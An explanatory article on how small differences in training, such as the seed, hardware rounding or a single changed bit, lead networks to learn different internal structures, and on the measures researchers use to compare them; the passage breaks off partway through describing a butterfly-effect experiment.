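# How small changes in training alter the internal structure a neural network learns

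## What architecture and objective leave open

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An input, such as an image or a sentence, passes through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The weights start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

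Developers mostly judge a trained network by its test score, its performance on examples kept out of training. The score is a poor guide to how the network computes its outputs, because two networks can earn the same score, or even give the same output for every input, through different calculations. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, therefore have to ask whether their explanation of one network would hold for another produced by the same training recipe. Anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour from the recipe alone has to know how much the recipe determines.

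### The recipe and its product

Four components make up a deep learning system in the account that Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed layout of the network, meaning how many layers it has, how many neurons sit in each and what connects to what. The data are the training examples, and the proportions of the different kinds among them form the data mix. The task, or objective, is a formula for the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right ones. The learning rule turns the loss into changes of the weights. In its plainest form, gradient descent, each step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and moves the weights θ a short way against it:

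θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The step size η is called the learning rate. The learning rate, the number of steps and the number of examples per step are hyperparameters, which are settings that people choose before training begins. The starting weights and the order of the data are random, and the computer generates both from a number called the random seed. A run is one complete training of one network.

Simon and colleagues stress that this process is fully observable, since a researcher can record every weight and gradient at every step. The outcome is still hard to predict because the components interact nonlinearly in a great many dimensions.

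A trained network's internal structure consists of the features and circuits it uses to compute its outputs, and the rule they implement. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations (the values the neurons take for a given input) that represents some property of the input. For example, a language model may have a direction along which its activations rise whenever the text is in French.

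A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example comes from transformers, the architecture of most language models. It consists of two attention heads, which are components that select earlier words and copy information from them. The first head marks each position with the word just before it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, the second head, called an induction head, locates the position marked "Harry", which contains "Potter", and raises the probability of "Potter" as the next word. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on the study of training, these heads form abruptly and early in training.

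A learned rule is the general procedure that the circuits carry out. For example, from "The dog will run" and "Will the dog run?" a learner of English could infer either "move the first auxiliary verb to the front" or "move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front". Both rules fit every simple sentence, but they give different results for "The dog that can bark will run". The main-clause rule produces "Will the dog that can bark run?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces "Can the dog that bark will run?" Biderman and colleagues cite experiments in which the composition of the training data determined whether language models learned hierarchical rules like the main-clause rule or surface shortcuts.

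### How equally good networks differ

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, together with all their connections, doesn't change the network's output, because the next layer adds up the same terms in another order. A layer of 20 neurons has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, such orderings, all with the same loss. In networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output the larger of 0 and their weighted sum, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Because of these symmetries, the seventh neuron in one training run has no particular relation to the seventh neuron in another, and a comparison of raw weights will turn up many differences that don't affect what the networks compute.

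Networks can also compute one and the same function in ways that no swapping or rescaling connects. Suppose a layer holds one neuron that outputs max(0, x), one that outputs max(0, −x) and one that passes x on unchanged. A network can build the absolute value |x| as

max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

or as

2·max(0, x) − x.

The two formulas agree for every number, so no test of outputs could distinguish the networks. An interpretability researcher could distinguish them by deleting the neuron max(0, −x). The first network would then fail on all negative inputs, while the second would work as before because it never used that neuron.

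Third, the functions themselves may differ on inputs that neither training nor testing covered. The formula 2·max(0, x) − max(0, x + 1) + 1 equals |x| everywhere between −1 and 1. Below −1 it stays at 1, so for x = −3 it gives 1 instead of 3. If all the examples lie between −1 and 1, the loss is the same for this formula as for |x|. Researchers call inputs of the kind seen in training in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically out-of-distribution.

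In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) compare a hand-built network for the same function, |x|, with trained ones. The hand-built network adds max(0, x) and max(0, −x) and is correct for every input. ReLU networks that learned |x| from examples on an interval mostly fail to extend it systematically beyond that interval. Lehman and Stanley add that the data do not single out |x| as the natural continuation. A triangle wave that repeats every two units fits the interval from −1 to 1 just as well, but at x = 2 it equals 0 rather than 2.

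How much of this counts as a difference depends on what one wants to explain. Biderman and colleagues observe that researchers who study a phenomenon across several seeds have already decided, usually without saying so, to treat anything specific to one seed as noise.

### Two weights worked in full

The smallest network that shows how training picks one solution among many has two weights. It multiplies its input x by a, multiplies the result by b, and so outputs abx. The task is to return the input unchanged. If the average of x² over the data is 1, the loss is

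L = ½(ab − 1)².

Every pair on the curve ab = 1 is perfect, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (100, 0.01). These pairs all compute the same function, and each can be rescaled into any other, so the differences between them are harmless. The architecture and the objective don't determine which pair training reaches, but the algebra gives its exact position.

The two components of the gradient are ∂L/∂a = (ab − 1)b and ∂L/∂b = (ab − 1)a. With very small steps the weights move almost continuously, and their speeds are

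da/dt = −(ab − 1)b and db/dt = −(ab − 1)a.

Now take the quantity a² − b² and ask how it changes along the way:

d(a² − b²)/dt = 2a·da/dt − 2b·db/dt = −2ab(ab − 1) + 2ab(ab − 1) = 0.

It does not change at all. Whatever value c it has at the start, it keeps to the end. At the end ab = 1, so b = 1/a, and a² − 1/a² = c. Multiplying by a² gives a quadratic equation in a², whose positive solution is

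a² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

For the start (3, 0.1), c = 9 − 0.01 = 8.99, so a² ≈ 9.10 and the weights end near (3.02, 0.33). For the start (1, 0.1), c = 0.99, so a² ≈ 1.61 and the weights end near (1.27, 0.79). The formula does not determine the sign of a, but the sign of the initial sum a + b does. This sum changes at the rate −(ab − 1)(a + b), so it never crosses zero, and weights that start with a positive sum both end up positive.

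| Start (a, b) | a² − b², start and end | End (a, b) | Product ab at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0.1) | 8.99 | (3.02, 0.33) | 1 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.99 | (1.27, 0.79) | 1 |
| (0.1, 1) | −0.99 | (0.79, 1.27) | 1 |
| (−1, 0.1) | 0.99 | (−1.27, −0.79) | 1 |

Training misses the target only if the weights start exactly on the line a = −b. They then move to (0, 0), where the gradient vanishes and training stops. The conservation law holds only for small steps, so with large ones the learning rate also affects where the weights end up.

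These solutions compute the same function but respond differently when their parameters change. Adding 0.1 to b makes the first network in the table multiply its input by about 1.30 instead of 1, and the second by about 1.13. The same holds in large networks, where outputs alone give little indication of what further training will do.

With a slightly different task, the choice of solution also affects the outputs. Suppose a network takes two inputs, u and v, and outputs pu + qv, and that in every training example u equals v and the correct output is u. The loss then depends only on p + q, which has to reach 1. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so p − q keeps its starting value. Training that starts at (p, q) = (0.8, 0) ends at (0.9, 0.1), and training that starts at (0, 0.8) ends at (0.1, 0.9). The two networks give the same output whenever u equals v, but when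 u = 1 and v = 0, the first outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

Alexander D'Amour and colleagues gave an early general statement of this problem in 2020, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but may behave very differently in use. Their concept concerns behaviour. Underdetermination, meaning that the architecture and objective allow several internal structures, is broader because it also covers networks that give the same output for every input but compute it differently.

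### One skull, two networks

Formulas can prove that different internal structures are possible, but it takes an experiment to show how much they differ in networks obtained in practice. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, found a setting where these differences are visible. Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates, the pixel's distance from the centre and a constant, and returns a hue, a saturation and a brightness. Running the network on every pixel in a grid produces an image that fully records its behaviour on that grid. The values of any hidden neuron across the grid also form an image, so one can look at every intermediate step of the computation.

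One network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Each visitor picked the ones they liked from 15 images, and an evolutionary algorithm named NEAT then mutated and crossed the networks that generated them, sometimes adding a neuron or a connection. Other visitors could continue from any picture in the public gallery. One line of descent led to a skull that nobody had planned. Kumar and colleagues trained the second network from random weights to reproduce this skull, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps over all 256 × 256 pixels, and the two skulls look the same.

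The networks have little in common internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons show lopsided patchworks of fine detail, and symmetry appears only in the output layer. Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the evolved network, changing single weights opened the mouth or made the skull wink, and the image remained a skull. In the trained network, it produced meaningless distortions and nearly always broke the symmetry. The networks for a butterfly and an apple differed in the same way; one weight in the evolved apple network only swings the stem.

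Kumar and colleagues call the disorderly kind a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of a face, in several disconnected places. It is also entangled, because each place affects features that should be independent of that regularity. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

NEAT grows irregular graphs, so to match the architectures, Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a layered one that performs the same computation. They gave the trained network the same layers and mix of activation functions, so it could represent the evolved solution. But the layered version is dense, with a possible connection from every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, and the evolved network leaves many of these connections at zero. When Kumar and colleagues tried gradient descent on the original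 sparse graph, it failed to reproduce the skull with any of the three seeds they used.

Wiring accounts for part of the gap. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring pattern inside the layered network, drew new values for the other weights and trained those. With suitable settings they got partly orderly features, many symmetric about the vertical axis, but training never recovered the organisation of the evolved original. They also trained dense networks and repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer, in one case going from 5,477 weights to 343, and the remaining features became more regular. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on the paper's measure, which is the share of weights that can be disturbed while the picture stays recognisable.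 The scores are rough because a vision-language model judges whether the picture is recognisable. Still, the zeros suggest that the result depends on which connections remain, not just on how few there are.

The evidence counts against two simple objections to the original study. Networks of plain ReLUs were fractured too, so the study's unusual mix of activation functions doesn't seem to explain the fracturing. Kumar and colleagues also tested whether pictures of single neurons had missed an orderly structure spread across combinations of neurons. Images of the main directions of variation in each layer were only slightly tidier, and the contrast between the two networks remained when they varied the weights along random directions.

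The cause of the difference is less clear, because several things differed at once. The evolved skull came from a different algorithm, a network that started small and grew, human selection, and a search with no target. Kumar and colleagues lean towards the lack of a target as the explanation. They cite a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images set as targets, and the resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human visitors with vision-language models and repeated the single-weight test on one of the resulting skulls. Most of the altered images still resembled skulls, but no single weight controlled a mouth or an eye. This places the network between the other two, though the comparison is weaker because it drew a different skull.

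Gradient descent can also learn more regular structure than it did in 2025. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) trained the same layered architecture on the butterfly and added a term to the loss. A small second network is trained to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and the added term penalises the first network where the reconstruction is poor. Irregular patterns are hard to compress, so the penalty favours regular ones. In successful runs the hidden neurons became more symmetric and followed the butterfly's shape, though the network fit the butterfly's body slightly worse. The added term thus narrowed the choice of structure that the picture loss alone had left open, although quality varied with the seed.

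The difference affects how networks respond to retraining, even when they produce identical pictures. Lehman and Stanley, who also worked on the original study, repeatedly retrained networks to change one part of the image and then change it back, for example opening and closing the skull's mouth over 30 cycles, and measured the damage to the rest. The evolved networks kept the face intact, while the trained ones gradually corrupted it, even with the best settings from a search over depth, width, optimizer and activation function. But all the networks degraded badly when the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, which fits no regularity in the evolved network.

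These findings come from tiny networks that each draw one picture, and most of the evidence comes from three pictures. The conclusion about the skull networks is based on looking at images of neurons, without the numerical measures of similarity that researchers apply to larger models. For language models, Kumar and colleagues offer only behavioural hints. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, as though it had separate procedures for counting different things. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. Kumar and colleagues concede that a single procedure for adding would explain its success no better than a patchwork of procedures that covers more cases, so the hypothesis remains unproven for large models.

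## How to tell whether two networks have the same internal structure

Kumar and colleagues could compare their skull networks by looking at a picture of every neuron. Language models have far too many neurons for that, so researchers use numerical measures, which often disagree. Some compare the networks' outputs, while others compare how the networks arrange inputs in activation space, what individual components do, where the networks lie in weight space, or how the outputs change when researchers alter the activations.

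### Behaviour on separating inputs

The coarsest measure uses outputs alone. A researcher takes two rules that both fit the training data, writes out-of-distribution inputs on which the rules give different answers, and counts how often a network f follows one of them, r:

score = (number of inputs x with f(x) = r(x)) / (number of inputs)

"The dog that can bark will run" is such an input for the two question-forming rules.

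Two networks with different scores must differ, but networks with equal scores may also differ. For example, the two networks that compute |x| by different formulas would always score the same, because both are correct for every number. The score can also magnify a trivial difference. If two training runs of the network that outputs pu + qv end at (p, q) = (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51), the resulting networks output 0.51 and 0.49 on the input u = 1, v = 0. A researcher who classifies any output above 0.5 as "follows u" would put these nearly identical networks in opposite classes.

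### Centered kernel alignment

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares activations. One runs both networks on the same n inputs and records a layer of each in a table, X for the first network and Y for the second, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. After subtracting every column's average, the linear version of CKA is

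CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. CKA equals the cosine between two lists, one for each network, that contain the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs. It therefore measures whether the same pairs of inputs produce similar activations in both networks. It ranges from 0 to 1 and can compare layers with different numbers of neurons.

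Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole activation space leaves CKA unchanged. CKA can also be high when two networks agree in only a few high-variance directions. Suppose each layer has 100 mutually uncorrelated neurons. One neuron is the same in both networks and has a variance of 100. The other 99 each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated to anything in the other network. With plenty of inputs, CKA is 100² / (100² + 99), or about 0.99.

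### Matching neurons and attention heads

Best-match similarity asks whether each component of one network has a counterpart in the other. For neurons, a natural choice is the correlation across inputs. The score of neuron i is its strongest correlation with any neuron j of the other network:

m(i) = max over j of |corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)|

A small example shows how much this can differ from CKA. A layer with two neurons receives four descriptions of the weather. In network A, the first neuron represents temperature and the second represents rain. Network B has A's activations rotated by 45 degrees, and network C has A's activations with the first neuron's values multiplied by 3.

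| | A | B (rotated) | C (stretched) |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | (1, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (3, 0) |
| cold | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (−3, 0) |
| wet | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) |
| dry | (0, −1) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, −1) |
| CKA with A | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Best match of each neuron in A | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |

For A and B, XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm √8. The four entries of XᵀY are all ±√2, so their squares sum to 8, and CKA = 8/8 = 1. Yet every neuron in A correlates at only ±0.71 with every neuron in B. In a layer of 1,024 neurons, a suitable rotation can reduce the size of every correlation to 1/32, about 0.03. The neurons in network C match those in A perfectly, but the CKA between A and C is only 0.78.

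If the next layer only takes weighted sums of these activations, it can undo either change, so all three networks can give the same outputs. But deleting a neuron affects them differently. Deleting the first neuron of A removes the difference between hot and cold but keeps the one between wet and dry. Deleting the first neuron of B makes hot indistinguishable from dry, and cold from wet. So the finding "neuron 1 represents temperature" is true of A but not of B, even though their CKA is perfect.

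How much a rotation matters depends on the layer. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives individual neurons a special role. In a transformer, every layer adds its output to the residual stream, a running vector for each token (a word or word piece). No step like the ReLU ties this vector to particular axes.

Attention heads are easier to compare across runs, because each head produces a table of how much every token attends to the tokens up to and including itself, and the tokens are the same in every run. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, flatten these tables into lists and take the cosine between them. For head i in one run and head j in the same layer of another, with attention tables Aᵢ(p) and Bⱼ(p) on prompt p,

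s(i, j) = average over prompts p of cos(Aᵢ(p), Bⱼ(p))

The stability of head i is the maximum of s(i, j) over j, averaged over all the other runs. Part of the reason for choosing this measure over CKA was a 2022 paper by MohammadReza Davari and colleagues on how CKA can give misleading results.

Taking the maximum lets several heads match the same partner, so a high average doesn't guarantee that each head has its own counterpart. An attention table records where a head reads but not what it copies, so two heads with different effects can match perfectly. When the search is limited to one layer, a head that does the same job one layer later counts as unmatched. Bali and colleagues also searched across all layers, which raised the scores slightly, as adding candidates necessarily does.

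Short prompts inflate the score because the first token can attend only to itself, so every head has the same attention pattern there. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token and one that always attends to the current token have a cosine of 1/T on a prompt of T tokens, which is 0.2 for 5 tokens and 0.02 for 50. This may explain a small part of the sharp drop in stability that Bali and colleagues saw with longer prompts.

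### The loss barrier

One can also compare the weights directly. The loss barrier measures how much the loss rises on the straight line between two trained networks with weights θ and θ′. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, define it as

barrier = max over α between 0 and 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

The two subtracted terms are the loss expected from interpolating between the endpoints. A barrier near zero suggests that both networks lie in the same valley of the loss and that averaging their weights will give a working network. The restriction to straight lines matters because theory and experiments suggest that curved low-loss paths may join most or even all good solutions.

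The barrier between two copies of one network can be large if their neurons are in different orders. The network for |x| has two hidden neurons with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1. Swapping the neurons gives incoming weights −1 and 1. Halfway between the two versions, both incoming weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. If the loss is half the squared error and x² averages 1, the barrier is ½. Restoring the original order makes the weights identical and reduces the barrier to 0.

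Real networks have too many possible neuron orders to try them all. Kwok and colleagues used algorithms that search for an order in which the two networks' weights or activations agree closely. The barrier measured after reordering is only an upper bound, since a better order may exist. If reordering removes the barrier, the networks differed mostly in the order of their neurons. If it doesn't, either the networks differ in function or the search missed a better order.

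Reordering neurons also doesn't undo rescaling of the weights. The two-weight network abx computes the same function at (a, b) = (100, 0.01) and (0.01, 100), but at the midpoint ab is about 2,500 and the loss ½(ab − 1)² is about 3.1 million. Trained networks rarely have weights this unbalanced, but the example shows that a barrier alone doesn't prove a difference in computation. Networks can also differ when there is no barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues compared such networks using angular CKA, which converts the CKA score into an angle from 0 to π/2, and still found differences. They suggest that the networks may treat individual examples differently.

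### Causal tests of an algorithm

None of these measures establishes which algorithm a network runs, but a causal test can check a hypothesis about it. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that one neuron holds the partial sum a + b, to which the network then adds c. On the input (1, 2, 4) the network outputs 7. The researcher runs it on (5, 3, 0), records the neuron's value, which should be 8, and pastes this value into the same neuron during a new run on (1, 2, 4). If the hypothesis is right, the output changes to 8 + 4 = 12. Another network might add just as well but hold a in one hidden neuron and b + c in another. Pasting the first neuron's value would then give 11, pasting the second's would give 4, and pasting both would give 8, so no combination gives 12.

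The general theory behind the test is causal abstraction. In the version that Sun and Toneva (2026) use in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a map π assigns groups of variables in the network to variables in the algorithm, and a second map ω translates interventions. Writing do(v ← f) for "replace the computation of v by f", they require

π(do(v ← f)) = do(π(v) ← ω(f))

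Under this test, a network implements an algorithm if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the algorithm. Two networks implement the same algorithm if both pass the test for it, even if the relevant neurons are in different places.

The test is designed to ignore differences in location and scale, but it works only for algorithms that somebody has thought of. A single network can fit several algorithms, so passing is weaker evidence than it seems. The result also depends heavily on which maps are allowed. If π can be any function, almost every network passes for almost every algorithm, a result that Sun and Toneva take from a 2025 paper by Denis Sutter and colleagues. The strict form of the test also exaggerates differences, because a network can only pass or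 fail. In deletion experiments, removing an important part may change little because transformers can contain backup circuits that take over only when the main one fails, as Bali and colleagues point out.

### Equivalence without a known algorithm

Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks share an interpretation when nobody knows what it is. An interpretation, for them, is a simplified causal model that abstracts a network's circuit and reproduces its output on a task to within a small error. Its implementations are all the settings of weights, in a given architecture, that it describes in this way. Two interpretations are equivalent if every implementation of one is also an implementation of the other. The approximate version needs a distance between sets. If I₁ and I₂ are the two sets of implementations, the interpretations are ε-equivalent when

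d(I₁, I₂) < ε

where d is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any member of either set lies from the nearest member of the other.

Nobody can list all implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They alter or disable components that don't affect a network's behaviour on the task, which produces a "sibling" with the same interpretation. They then check whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its sibling or to those of the second network. Closeness here means how well a linear map can turn one set of activations into the other and back. They repeat the check with the roles exchanged. If the two networks share an interpretation, the sibling should win about half the time; otherwise it should nearly always win. With s as the total number of sibling wins in n rounds of two checks each, the score is

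congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the sibling always wins.

One test with known answers used six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, 100 transformers were built with varying depths and widths, and all 600 were at least 96 per cent accurate. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

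Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 models with Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Earlier circuit studies also found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. But Sun and Toneva used those studies to decide which components were safe to alter, so their result isn't fully independent of them. Some small Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not establish why.

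Intermediate congruity scores are hard to interpret. GPT-2's processing when predicting ordinary text and its processing when labelling parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48. This is slightly above the average among the sorting algorithms, though nobody would say that the two tasks share one algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also prove that similarity of activations limits how far apart two interpretations can be. With the approximation errors left out, their two bounds are

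d_repr / (K + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr

Here d_interp is the distance between the interpretations, d_repr is the distance between the activations, and K measures how sharply the activations can change when the circuit changes. κ₁ and κ₂ are the largest distances between any two implementations of the first and second interpretations, respectively. A vague interpretation has very different implementations, which makes its κ large and the upper bound nearly useless.

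Whether two networks have the same internal structure depends partly on how much detail an interpretation includes. For example, one algorithm sorts a list and checks that the differences between neighbours are all equal. Another sorts the list in descending order, adds each number's position to it and checks that the sums are equal. They count as the same algorithm when described as "sort, then test", but their individual steps differ.

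A comparison of two networks must specify the level of description at which they have to match. Sun and Toneva show that if a match at any one level is enough, having the same interpretation means no more than having the same outputs. Any two networks with the same outputs on a task match at the level of a single step from input to output, and both are simplifications of a third network that runs the two side by side and averages their results. At the other extreme, if the interpretation is the complete circuit and each of its variables has a fixed place, only networks with identical weights count as equivalent. In the congruity test, the choice of components to alter sets the level.

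### Do different models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared representation of the world that produced the data. Part of their evidence was that the better language models were at predicting text, the more closely their activations resembled those of vision models. Simon and colleagues cite similar findings for networks with different starting weights, widths and training objectives. They also describe image generators with different architectures that turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

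A theoretical reason to expect convergence comes from van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*. They treat the parts of a network before and after a hidden layer as arbitrary smooth functions and follow two inputs, x₁ and x₂, with targets y₁ and y₂. If the starting weights are small, the activations h₁ and h₂ end up at a distance given by

‖h₂ − h₁‖² ≈ c · ‖x₂ − x₁‖ · ‖y₂ − y₁‖

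In the theory, the architecture matters only through c, which depends on how fast the two parts learn. If c is about the same for all pairs of inputs, networks trained on the same data will arrange those inputs alike, apart from overall scale. But if the starting weights are large, their random values continue to influence the arrangement. After van Rossem and Saxe fitted the learning speeds, the theory described several architectures well, but mostly on datasets of two points, so these results give little direct support to claims about large models.

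CKA can give unrelated layers a high score if they are wide. Suppose two layers of d neurons produce unrelated Gaussian noise on n inputs. Their CKA should be 0, but it is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs. The activations of real networks are correlated, which usually lowers this baseline, but it still rises with width. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies this effect and a second one caused by depth. Researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. Because larger models are both wider and deeper, their scores would rise with size even if their internal structures did not become more similar.

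Their remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, so that its activations no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score many times. If τ is the value that only 5 per cent of scores exceed, a raw score s becomes

s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

With τ = 0.5, a raw CKA of 0.6 is corrected to 0.2. To correct a maximum over layers, Gröger and colleagues shuffle all layers in the same way and take the maximum after each shuffle. Other researchers have proposed debiased versions of CKA. Gröger and colleagues' procedure closely reproduces those corrections, and it works for any measure.

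They applied it to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 images with captions. Before calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86, and afterwards it was 0.45. For mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN), it stayed near 0.85. This measure finds the k inputs closest to each input i in both models, N(i) and N′(i), and averages the overlap:

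mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| / k

The chance level of the neighbour-overlap score is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared and n is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.01, whatever the network's width. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models come to agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry. They regard this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. They see no systematic rise with model size in the calibrated CKA scores, although a correlation of 0.45 is still a weak trend.

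*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but concedes that Huh's work shows a link with performance only when similarity is measured by neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues also found the link in raw CKA scores, but most of it was an artefact of size.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing mKNN with CKA changes two things at once, because mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and also depends on numerical similarities. To separate the two, the paper introduces a global measure that does not compare distances. For each model, it connects all n inputs with a minimum spanning tree, the n − 1 links with the smallest total length, and then counts the links that the two models' trees share. On the same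 204 pairs, this overlap also tended to grow with model size after calibration, and its rank correlation with mKNN was 0.968.

They next gave each shared link, with lengths D and D′ in the two models after rescaling, a weight of exp(−|log D − log D′|/τ), where τ now sets how much disagreement is tolerated. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour and tree scores fell to 39 and 35 per cent of their former values. At τ = 0.01, where a 1 per cent difference in length cuts the weight to 0.37, they fell to about 6 per cent. A stricter formula has to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the scores' growth with model size also faded, which is stronger evidence of disagreement about distances. They conclude that models converge on which inputs belong together, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

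However, the tree is partly a local measure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, which may partly explain why it agrees closely with mKNN. Neither measure shows whether single components match. The weather network A and its rotated copy B have the same distances between inputs, and therefore the same neighbours and the same tree, yet no neuron in A has an exact counterpart in B.

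## How a tiny early difference grows during training

Two training runs with different random seeds end with different weights, but even repeating a run with the same seed on the same machine can produce a different network.

### Rounding errors and single bits

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect the sum. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) divides large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can change from run to run. Different types of GPU also schedule the work differently, as *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) points out.

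*Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of a small network that sorts scientific papers by subject. With nondeterministic operations, the runs produced 1,000 different sets of weights within 10 epochs (passes through the training data), all with similar losses. Deterministic software avoids this but runs more slowly. It increased this network's training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds, and Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, measured overheads of up to 746 per cent on widely used GPUs.

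Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, varied sources of randomness separately to find out which matter most. They trained a ResNet-14, a 14-layer image network with shortcuts around some of its layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Each row of the table comes from 100 runs. In the last row, the runs differed only in the last binary digit of one starting weight, for example −0.0066514308 instead of −0.0066514313.

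| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| All starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding on the GPU | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Training amplifies any difference in the weights, whatever its origin, to roughly the same level, so the effects of separate differences don't accumulate. In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end, both networks were about 90 per cent accurate. In networks without a hidden layer, whose loss is convex, meaning that it has no separate valleys, one-bit changes left every test prediction the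 same. Adding a single hidden layer made the predictions vary again.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues studied how early in training one can tell which valley of the loss a network will end up in. They trained a network for a while, copied it, and finished training the copies with different data orders and image augmentations. They called the resulting networks linearly mode connected if there was no loss barrier between them. According to *Model Merging* (2026), standard image networks become stable early in training, meaning that copies made after that point end up connected. Stability also mattered for pruning, because the sparsest subnetworks could reach full accuracy only when the full network was stable.

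### The butterfly-effect experiment

In Frankle and colleagues' procedure, the copies receive different noise at every step after the split. A barrier at the end could therefore come from one early difference that training amplified or from thousands of later ones that accumulated. Kwok and colleagues separated these possibilities by allowing only one difference:

1. Choose the starting weights θ₀, either at random or from a pre-trained network.
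2. Train the network for t steps, which gives the weights θₜ.
3. Copy it and change one copy to θ′ₜ = θₜ + σε, where ε is a perturbation about as large as the network's initial weights and σ sets its relative size. For example, σ = 0.01 means a change of about 1 per cent.
4. Train both copies to the final step T with the same examples in the same order, the same augmentations and deterministic arithmetic.
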